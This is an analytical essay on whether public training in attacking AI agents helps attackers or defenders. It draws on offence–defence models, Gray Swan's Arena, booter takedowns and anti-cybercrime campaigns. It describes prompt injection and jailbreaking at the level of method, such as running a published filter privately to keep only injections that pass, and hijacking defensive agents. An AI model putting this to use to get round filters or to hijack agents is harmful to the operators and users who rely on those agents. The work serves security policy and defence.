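Shevlane and Dafoe propose a framework for judging how much disclosing a piece of knowledge would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. For both sides, the effect depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and on whether they can understand and apply it. For defenders, it also depends on how many more people would start working on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it would be to distribute.

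The people who gain most from a publication are those who can apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". The range depends on what the publication contains. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, the zone includes nearly all skilled people. If the publication includes a finished attack program, the zone also extends to people with almost no skill.

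Disclosure suits ordinary software because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically. Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, since the design of a uranium centrifuge helps people make a bomb without helping anyone build a better shelter.

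Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. But they were mainly considering AI that deceives people. In one of their examples, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the phone. A software patch can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice, whereas an AI agent's developer can retrain it and its operator can limit what it does. Their framework applies to attacks on agents, but their pessimistic conclusion doesn't necessarily.

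### Applying the framework to attack skills

Because jailbreaks are freely available, people who only want to copy an attack could probably do so without public training, but people who want to find new attacks are less likely to have the skill without it. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable wrongdoers when judging what attackers would already know. A state may have its own experts, but that doesn't show that a small gang would have learned the same skill.

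Defenders may also have the knowledge already, as Shevlane and Dafoe expected of large technology companies, but a shop that has built its own agent probably doesn't. Public training therefore helps the weakest defenders most, provided that their staff take the courses.

A research paper mainly helps readers who know enough to use it but couldn't have worked out its contents themselves. A course can also bring people with less knowledge up to that level, because a teacher explains what the paper leaves out and exercises reveal mistakes. Attacks on agents also require less background than attacks on networks. For both reasons, more people could misuse this knowledge, but it is just as easy for a shop's web designer to learn to test the shop's agent.

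The comparison with software is weakest when it comes to fixes, because a vendor can patch a flaw but can't remove a skill people have learned. Suppose ten former students each use a different attack to hijack an agent, and the developer blocks all ten. If they had only read about those attacks, they would have nothing left to use, but if they know how to find attacks, they can start looking for new ones the next day.

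A general skill loses value when designers remove a whole class of weakness, but nobody has yet done that for prompt injection. Even a lasting skill doesn't automatically give attackers an advantage, because trained defenders keep it too and can test every new version of an agent. The imbalance arises because an attacker needs an attack that works today, while a defender needs a fix that will still hold after the attacker has tried to get round it.

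Lessons about defence can also help attackers. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", the paper that introduced Grover, found that after a detector filtered out the fake articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector was retrained on many new examples. An attacker who can run a published filter privately can likewise keep only the prompt injections that pass it.

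The difficulty of spreading a fix varies more among agents than among the programs Rescorla studied. Hosted agents are easier to fix than those programs were. An agent built on a downloaded model may be closer in difficulty to the master-key locks, because its operator may have adapted the old model so heavily that replacing it would take weeks.

### When both sides improve

Training improves attackers and defenders together, so it matters how the offence–defence balance (how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend) changes as both sides grow. Garfinkel and Dafoe study this with a simple model of zero-days. A system has N flaws. Attackers find A of them and defenders find and fix D of them, both at random. The expected number of flaws that attackers have found and defenders haven't is

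A · (N − D)/N

Suppose there are 100 flaws, attackers find each one with chance x, and defenders fix each one with the same chance. On average, attackers find 100·x flaws and a share 1 − x of those is still open, so attackers can exploit 100·x(1 − x) flaws.

| x | Flaws attackers find | Share of those still open | Flaws that stay exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
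| 0.9 | 90 | 10% | 9 |

When both sides are weak, they rarely find the same flaws, so attackers can use almost everything they find. Once both are strong, defenders have already fixed most of what attackers find. Improvement on both sides therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later, with the turning point at x = 0.5.

The same course could raise or lower risk, depending on how capable attackers and defenders already are. The number of exploitable flaws rises from 9 to 16 if training moves both sides from 0.1 to 0.2, but falls from 16 to 9 if it moves them from 0.8 to 0.9. The starting point also matters when one side gains more than the other. If both sides start at 0.1 and attackers improve by one percentage point, defenders have to improve by about eight points to keep the number at 9. If both start at 0.9, defenders need to improve by only about a tenth of a point.

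In the model, the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both tend to find the same flaws, defenders do better. With x at 0.5, attackers find 50 flaws, and defenders would normally have fixed 25 of them. If similar tools lead defenders to find and fix 40 of those 50, only ten stay open. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that automated tools may increase this overlap. Courses might too, if attackers and defenders learn the same methods from the same labs. In that case, the similarity among trainees that limits how many new weaknesses they find would also help defenders fix the flaws that attackers find.

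### If flaws never run out or fixes are incomplete

Defenders win in the long run only if they can cover nearly every weak point and if covering one stops attacks there. Garfinkel and Dafoe contrast this with missile defence, where interceptors sometimes miss and a ship can't completely surround itself with them. If one interceptor meets each missile and stops it 80% of the time, about two missiles get through when ten are fired and about 20 when 100 are fired. The attacker therefore keeps gaining as both sides invest more.

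Fixing flaws protects less when the stock of flaws is very large, because defenders are less likely to find the same ones as attackers. If attackers and defenders each find 50 flaws at random out of 100, 25 of the attackers' flaws stay exploitable on average. Out of 1,000, the average is between 47 and 48, and out of 100,000 it is almost 50. With a stock that large, doubling the effort on both sides would nearly double the number of exploitable flaws. This is Rescorla's worry in another form, since defenders gain little by fixing flaws that attackers would never have found.

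Agents accept ordinary language, so an attacker can word an injection in endless ways. Thousands of those wordings may use one method, so the number of weaknesses may be limited if we count methods instead of wordings. But fixes are then less complete, because a developer who blocks the known wordings of a method may leave others open. Unless developers learn to block whole methods, one of the model's two main assumptions fails whichever way we count.

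If a fix has probability q of holding when someone attacks the same weakness again, the number of exploitable flaws becomes 100·x(1 − qx).

| Chance that a fix holds | x = 0.1 | x = 0.5 | x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 25 | 9 |
| 80% | 9.2 | 30 | 25.2 |
| 50% | 9.5 | 37.5 | 49.5 |

If each fix holds with probability q, the turning point moves to x = 1/(2q), where x is the share of flaws each side has found. If fixes hold 80% of the time, further growth in x favours defenders only after both sides have found 62.5% of the flaws. If fixes hold half the time or less, it never does. So if most fixes for prompt injection fail against a reworded attack, training both sides equally will keep increasing the number of usable attacks.

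The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. But developers release new AI models every few months and connect agents to new tools, which creates places to attack that neither side has searched. Two sides that have found 90% of the flaws in this year's agent may start with only about 10% of the flaws found in part of next year's.

A low count of exploitable flaws, such as nine, still leaves a system unsafe if an attacker needs only one. Even with perfect fixes, both sides would have to find about 99 of the 100 flaws before the expected number of exploitable ones fell below one. The count matters more when each flaw exposes different victims, or when owners notice an attack and fix the flaw it used, because an attacker then needs a steady supply of new ones.

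### The balance for AI agents

Recent writing on AI and the offence–defence balance is mostly about AI that attacks ordinary software, so it gives only indirect evidence about training people to attack AI agents. Few people have studied the balance when the agent is the target.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI helps attackers more than defenders. An AI agent doesn't have to be an expert hacker to be useful, because it can attack many systems at once. Criminals can therefore go after small or unusual systems that weren't previously worth the effort. These include many companies' home-made agents. If those agents become worth attacking, people who know how to hijack agents will have many more targets, most of them without a security team.

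*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) adds that AI can write a convincing but false report of a flaw in seconds, while an expert may need hours or days to check it. The flaw reports that training produces, one of its main benefits, could therefore become a burden. If one in 20 reports from newly trained people were correct and each took three hours to check, a vendor would spend 60 hours on each real flaw, and a small firm might stop reading reports altogether. The paper also cites research on attackers who hide new flaws in proposed repairs. In that research, attacking cost about a thousandth as much as defending, and automated defences caught only about 62% of the attacks.

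It also notes that defensive AI agents are vulnerable to prompt injection. Someone trained to hijack a shopping assistant may therefore have learned something about disabling the agent that guards a company's network. That makes the skill more valuable to criminals as companies rely more on AI for defence.

The case that agents can favour defenders draws partly on a contest in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), in which AI agents attacked and defended the same computer systems on 23 "battlegrounds". Defending agents succeeded 23.9% of the time when they also had to keep their services running, and 15.2% when they had to prevent every intrusion. Neither rate differed significantly from the attackers' success rate. *Cybersecurity AI* treats this as evidence against an inherent advantage for attackers, and says the outcome depends on how quickly defenders adopt the tools. With so few battlegrounds,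 though, the contest could have missed a sizeable advantage for either side.

Developers of hosted agents also have advantages that the contest didn't test. They can see the attacks people try on their systems, and they can afford to run automated attackers for far longer than most criminals, so they might find most practical attack methods first. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* suggests that defensive AI may restore the balance in the long run.

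These advantages help only if defenders use them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument to organisations that are slow to adopt new technology, points out that growth on both sides brings the expected benefit only if companies invest in defence. If attackers' chance of finding each flaw in the 100-flaw model rises from 0.1 to 0.5 while a slow company's chance stays at 0.1, the company's exploitable flaws rise from 9 to 45. A large developer could pass the turning point while thousands of its customers remain far below it.

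The case for disclosure in ordinary software therefore carries over best to telling the developer of a hosted agent about a particular attack, because the developer can act before criminals learn of it. It carries over less well to teaching a general skill in public, because a student can still look for another attack after one is blocked. It is weakest where operators run old copies of downloaded models, because attackers can practice on the same model unnoticed and the operators may never install a fix.

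## How the design of training changes its effect

Organisers of public training in attacking AI agents decide who may take part; whether students learn principles, working attacks or ready-made tools; whether they also learn to defend agents and report weaknesses; and who can see the attacks they produce. Each choice changes different terms in the break-even condition, so one course could lower overall risk while another on the same subject raises it.

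### Gray Swan's Arena

The Arena is an online platform where people compete for prizes by getting AI models to break their rules. Gray Swan opened it in September 2024 and has since run 19 challenges, tested 147 models and paid out more than $1 million, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The Arena relaunched in October 2026 with a contest in indirect prompt injection. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection funded the $300,000 in prizes.

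Entrants in Gray Swan's public competitions attack models that have safeguards. The company also runs private arenas for leading developers, sometimes with models that lack safeguards. Only vetted people who have signed confidentiality agreements can enter these arenas. Beginners can practise on easier challenges between competitions and earn training certificates. Gray Swan invites top performers to work on real testing jobs.

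Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models. In 2024 the targets were mostly chatbots, and the Arena's top performer was a Melbourne lawyer who happened to be good at tricking them. Setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical knowledge. The Arena's Discord group grew to about 15,000 people and hasn't shrunk, but Fredrikson says it would have shrunk without a lot of work to keep members engaged. He also thinks an undergraduate, even in a non-technical field, could probably go from complete beginner to "pretty competent" without years of experience.

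Both remarks suit Gray Swan's business. Its *Test Safety at Scale* offers developers access to more than 23,000 attackers, so the company gains if customers think such people are scarce and if newcomers think they can join them. The company also sells an automated attacker and a monitoring product, and its *Latest News* announces $40 million from investors.

The remarks may still be true. In one set of Arena results covering 26 models, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants (26%) ever succeeded, although some of the others may have tried only a few times. If attacking agents is getting harder to learn alone but stays easy to teach, training matters more for both misusers and defenders. Fewer misusers would have learned the skill without it, so c falls, and each able defender is harder to replace.

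### Who gets in

Vetting is meant to reduce N, the number of people trained, and m, the share who misuse the skill. It also lowers r, because fewer people then look for weaknesses.

In the earlier invented example, an open course trains 10,000 people and adds 10,000 attempts to an existing million. A vetted course that trains 2,000 people with a fifth of the misuse rate would add only 400. If the open course's trainees make discoveries that cut the success rate of all attacks by 3%, and discoveries are proportional to the number of trainees, the vetted course would cut it by 0.6%.

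| Effectiveness of new attackers | Open course | Vetted course |
|---|---|---|
| Average (k = 1) | Risk falls by 2.0% | Risk falls by 0.6% |
| Ten times the average (k = 10) | Risk rises by 6.7% | Risk falls by 0.2% |

With these numbers, vetting is the better choice once new attackers are more than about 2.6 times as effective as the average.

If organisers could select for talent, a vetted group would find more weaknesses than its size suggests, but credentials are a poor guide to talent. Gray Swan says some of its best attackers started with no formal background. Requiring a security degree might have excluded some of the four people who found the most general attacks in Gray Swan's competition on agents.

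The Arena avoids part of this loss by letting anyone compete in public and vetting people only for the private arenas. Neither a high score nor proof of identity shows that someone has good intentions, but people who know that a company has their name on file have more to lose by misusing what they learn.

AI companies put similar limits on access to powerful models. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets people verify their identity to get fuller help with security work. Identity checks suit models better than they suit lessons, because a company can monitor how a verified user behaves and withdraw access.

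Vetting also achieves more when people can't get the same thing elsewhere. Few outsiders can get an unguarded version of a leading closed model, but anyone a training course rejects can take a free course instead.

### Principles, working attacks or ready-made tools

Working attacks mostly help people who copy them, and they lose much of their value to both attackers and defenders once developers block them. The principles behind attacks stay useful for longer, but they also help the few people who invent new attacks, so a course that leaves out working attacks isn't automatically safer.

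Ready-made tools can raise *a*, the number of attempts per attacker, and they let people with no training attack. The closest parallel is the market for "booters", websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops working. Customers need no skill and typically pay $10 to $20 a month.

If easy access to tools leads to more attacks, closing booters should reduce them. Collier, Thomas and colleagues tested this in *Booting the Booters* with records from decoy servers that attackers had tried to use. They modelled the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019 and found five periods when it fell well below the expected level.

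| Event at the start of the period | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A large hacking forum closes its booter section (October 2016) | −30% | 13 weeks |
| A British court sentences a teenager over the booter vDOS (December 2017) | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down the booter Webstresser (April 2018) | −21% | 3 weeks |
| A US court sentences an author of the Mirai attack software, and the authorities take other action (October 2018) | −40% | 8 weeks |
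| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests (December 2018) | −32% | 10 weeks |

Collier and colleagues looked for falls in the data and then matched them to events. They had more than a dozen events to choose from, so some matches could be coincidences. They found no consistent effect from court cases. The fall after the forum closed its booter section is particularly relevant because nobody's skill had changed, and buyers had only lost a convenient place to find sellers.

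The effects didn't last, however. *Taking Down Booters*, a post by Cambridge researchers on Light Blue Touchpaper, describes two later rounds of takedowns. Attacks recovered about six weeks after one, and the other, in May 2023, had almost no measurable effect. Some operators who quit offered their source code for sale, which could help others start new services. Keeping a powerful tool private from the start is therefore much easier than removing it once people have copies.

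If the organiser withholds tools, a small firm that can't write its own testing software may not test its agent at all. As a compromise, the organiser can run the tool on its own computers and use it only on agents whose owners have agreed. The firm then gets the results without anyone receiving a copy of the tool.

Some countries also restrict attack tools by law. The UK's Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to supply a tool believing that someone is likely to use it for a computer offence. In 2007, Germany made it a crime to produce or distribute programs whose purpose is hacking. Security professionals feared that this law covered their own tools, but Germany's constitutional court held in 2009 that the law doesn't cover a program merely because someone could use it for a crime.

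These laws are hard to apply to attacks on agents because the "tool" may be a paragraph of ordinary English. A strict ban could cover a lecture or a research paper, while one that depends on intent would not affect most public courses. A ban also needs enforcement. Running a booter is illegal in most countries, but operators interviewed by researchers in 2014 weren't worried about the police.

### Defence, reporting and a lawful use for the skill

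Lessons in defence and reporting should raise r, because a trainee who knows how to limit an agent's permissions, or whom to tell about a weakness, is more likely to make someone safer. They may also lower m if they give students a better use for the skill. Their main drawback for defenders is that they leave less course time for attack practice. The evidence for these lessons is limited. Mink compared an attack course with a defence course, but nobody seems to have compared attack courses with and without lessons on reporting.

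Some contests try to combine attack and defence in one exercise. CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026) announces a public game with $100,000 in prizes in which players manipulate a fictional enemy's AI agents. The company's press release says players learn what it takes to secure agents. They may, but they practise hijacking them, and the skill is the same whether or not the target is a fictional enemy.

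Whether people report weaknesses also depends on the law. A contest permits entrants to attack its own agents, but not an online shop's AI agent. Entrants who test the shop's agent anyway may have broken the law, and may not report a weakness they find because they fear prosecution.

In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main American hacking law. The policy covers testing that aims to find or fix a flaw and avoids harm. It doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing, and a developer can still close the account of someone who breaks its terms of use. Firms can further reduce researchers' legal risk by publishing what outsiders may test. This protection should lead to more reports of flaws, but it could also give attackers an excuse, so the terms need to exclude anyone who takes data or money.

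Paid work gives skilled people another reason to stay within the law. In June 2025, Gray Swan (2025) reported hiring more than ten contractors and several full-time staff from the Arena's participants. It has also claimed to have connected "dozens" of people to contracts and jobs. Even 100 jobs would reach less than 1% of a community of 15,000. But the jobs would probably go to the most capable people, who could do the most harm as criminals. Nobody knows whether any of them would otherwise have turned to crime.

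### Campaigns to steer young people away from cybercrime

Police forces have tried to divert young people more directly, and researchers have measured some of the results. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts to warn young people who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal.

Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American targets, setting each country's index to 100 in June 2016. During 2017 both were rising, with trend slopes of 3.2 for the UK and 5.3 for the US. While the adverts ran, the American slope increased to 6.8 and the British one fell to −0.1. The researchers believe the adverts caused a "clear and lasting reduction" in attacks on the UK, but these attacks levelled off rather than fell until August 2018, then rose sharply. The campaign may have discouraged new customers more than existing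 ones.

Other events could explain part of the difference. A British court sentenced the vDOS teenager in the month the adverts began, although the drop that followed lasted only about three weeks. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023) point out in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* that the National Crime Agency was also visiting potential offenders at home and running workshops for them.

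Moneva and Leukfeldt evaluated seven later advertising campaigns in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden. People who clicked on the adverts saw a police page about the law and about legal ways to pursue an interest in security. The researchers compared attacks on each country with attacks on similar countries that had no campaign. Attacks fell by 36% in Portugal but rose by 30% during one of the Dutch campaigns. The other five results ranged from a 27% fall to a 14% rise, and none was statistically significant.

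These estimates are too imprecise to show that the adverts failed. The Danish one is consistent with anything from a 52% fall to a 12% rise, and the Finnish one with anything from a 41% fall to more than a doubling. The data also record the victims' locations, not the attackers'. In records from one booter, only 48% of the attacks on Dutch targets came from within the Netherlands, so a national campaign would have missed the customers behind the other 52%.

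The British result might have depended on the home visits, either alone or combined with the adverts. If so, a warning on a course's sign-up page won't do much, and organisers would need to talk to the few students whose behaviour worries them. A university teacher can do that, but the maker of a free lab doesn't know who is using it. Police could show adverts for legal practice labs to people who search for ways to hijack agents, although Collins (2019) notes that such targeted messages raise questions about who holds the police to account.

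### What happens to the attacks

Reporting an attack to the right developer can raise r, while leaking it lowers r by helping criminals who never took a course. After Gray Swan's competition on agents, Dziemian and colleagues strongly favoured secrecy. They released 95 attacks, equal to about 3.5% of the 2,679 in their benchmark, and gave only outlines of the attacks that worked most widely.

Keeping the attacks secret also hinders defenders. An independent researcher can't check most of the results or train a new defence on the attacks, and a small firm can't try them on its own agent. Dziemian and colleagues partly address this by offering to run the full set against a model on request. The firm would learn how often its model fails, but it might not learn which wording caused each failure, and it would need to know that to fix the problem. It would also depend on a company that sells security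 testing.

Withholding the attacks also preserves their value as a test. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of models' training data. A model trained on those exact items could score well without resisting new attacks any better.

Entrants also have copies of their attacks. The rules of Gray Swan's *Proving Ground*, a series of weekly practice challenges that began in 2025, forbid them to share jailbreaks until 30 days after an event ends. The delay helps a developer who can update a hosted model within a month, but it may not help someone running an old downloaded model. After the 30 days, an entrant could apparently publish the kind of attack that the competition's organisers chose to withhold. The confidentiality agreements in the private arenas offer more control over participants who honour them.

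Organisers also influence which attacks people produce by choosing what to reward. The practice challenges award ten points for every success, so 100 rewordings of one trick could earn 1,000 points while a new method would earn only ten, unless the platform rejects near-copies. For a small contest at the DEF CON conference in 2025, Gray Swan instead offered four prizes of $250 for the attacks that most impressed its judges.

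Rewarding originality is probably more useful to developers, given what He and colleagues found when they rewarded software for new methods. It would require little from organisers beyond the judges' time. But a new method is also more useful to a criminal than another version of an old one, so contests that reward originality have more reason to control what happens to the results.

### Objections to gating

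Strict entry rules shut out people who pose little danger. A talented student in a poor country may have no employer to vouch for them and no money for a $1,750 course. A five-person business may not be able to spare anyone for vetting, even though its home-made agent may be easier to hijack than a large company's. If only big firms can train their staff, attackers may move on to the victims least able to bear the losses.

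Organisers have good reason not to restrict all training. Beginners' lessons on undefended chatbots add little risk, since most people can trick such chatbots without help. Organisers can leave those lessons free and open, and restrict only unguarded models, automated attack tools and attacks that developers haven't yet blocked. Sponsors could pay for poorer students' places, and organisers could accept good results in public challenges instead of a degree or an employer's reference. A small shop can learn to limit its agent's permissions without passing any check.

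A harder objection to answer is that determined attackers get round any access restriction. They can borrow someone's identity, practise on a downloaded model or buy a tool from a criminal, so the rules may burden honest people without stopping any serious attacker. The recovery of the booter market supports this view.

But many attackers aren't determined. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. Some of the others probably found another service, but many may have given up over a small inconvenience. Even so, vDOS probably stayed profitable until the police arrested its operators.

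Restricting access to attack training might work the same way, deterring many casual misusers while a few committed ones get through. Even a weak identity check could be worthwhile if casual attackers do most of the harm. If a handful of skilled people do most of it, organisers should put more effort into controlling the tools and attacks that such people could pass on to others.
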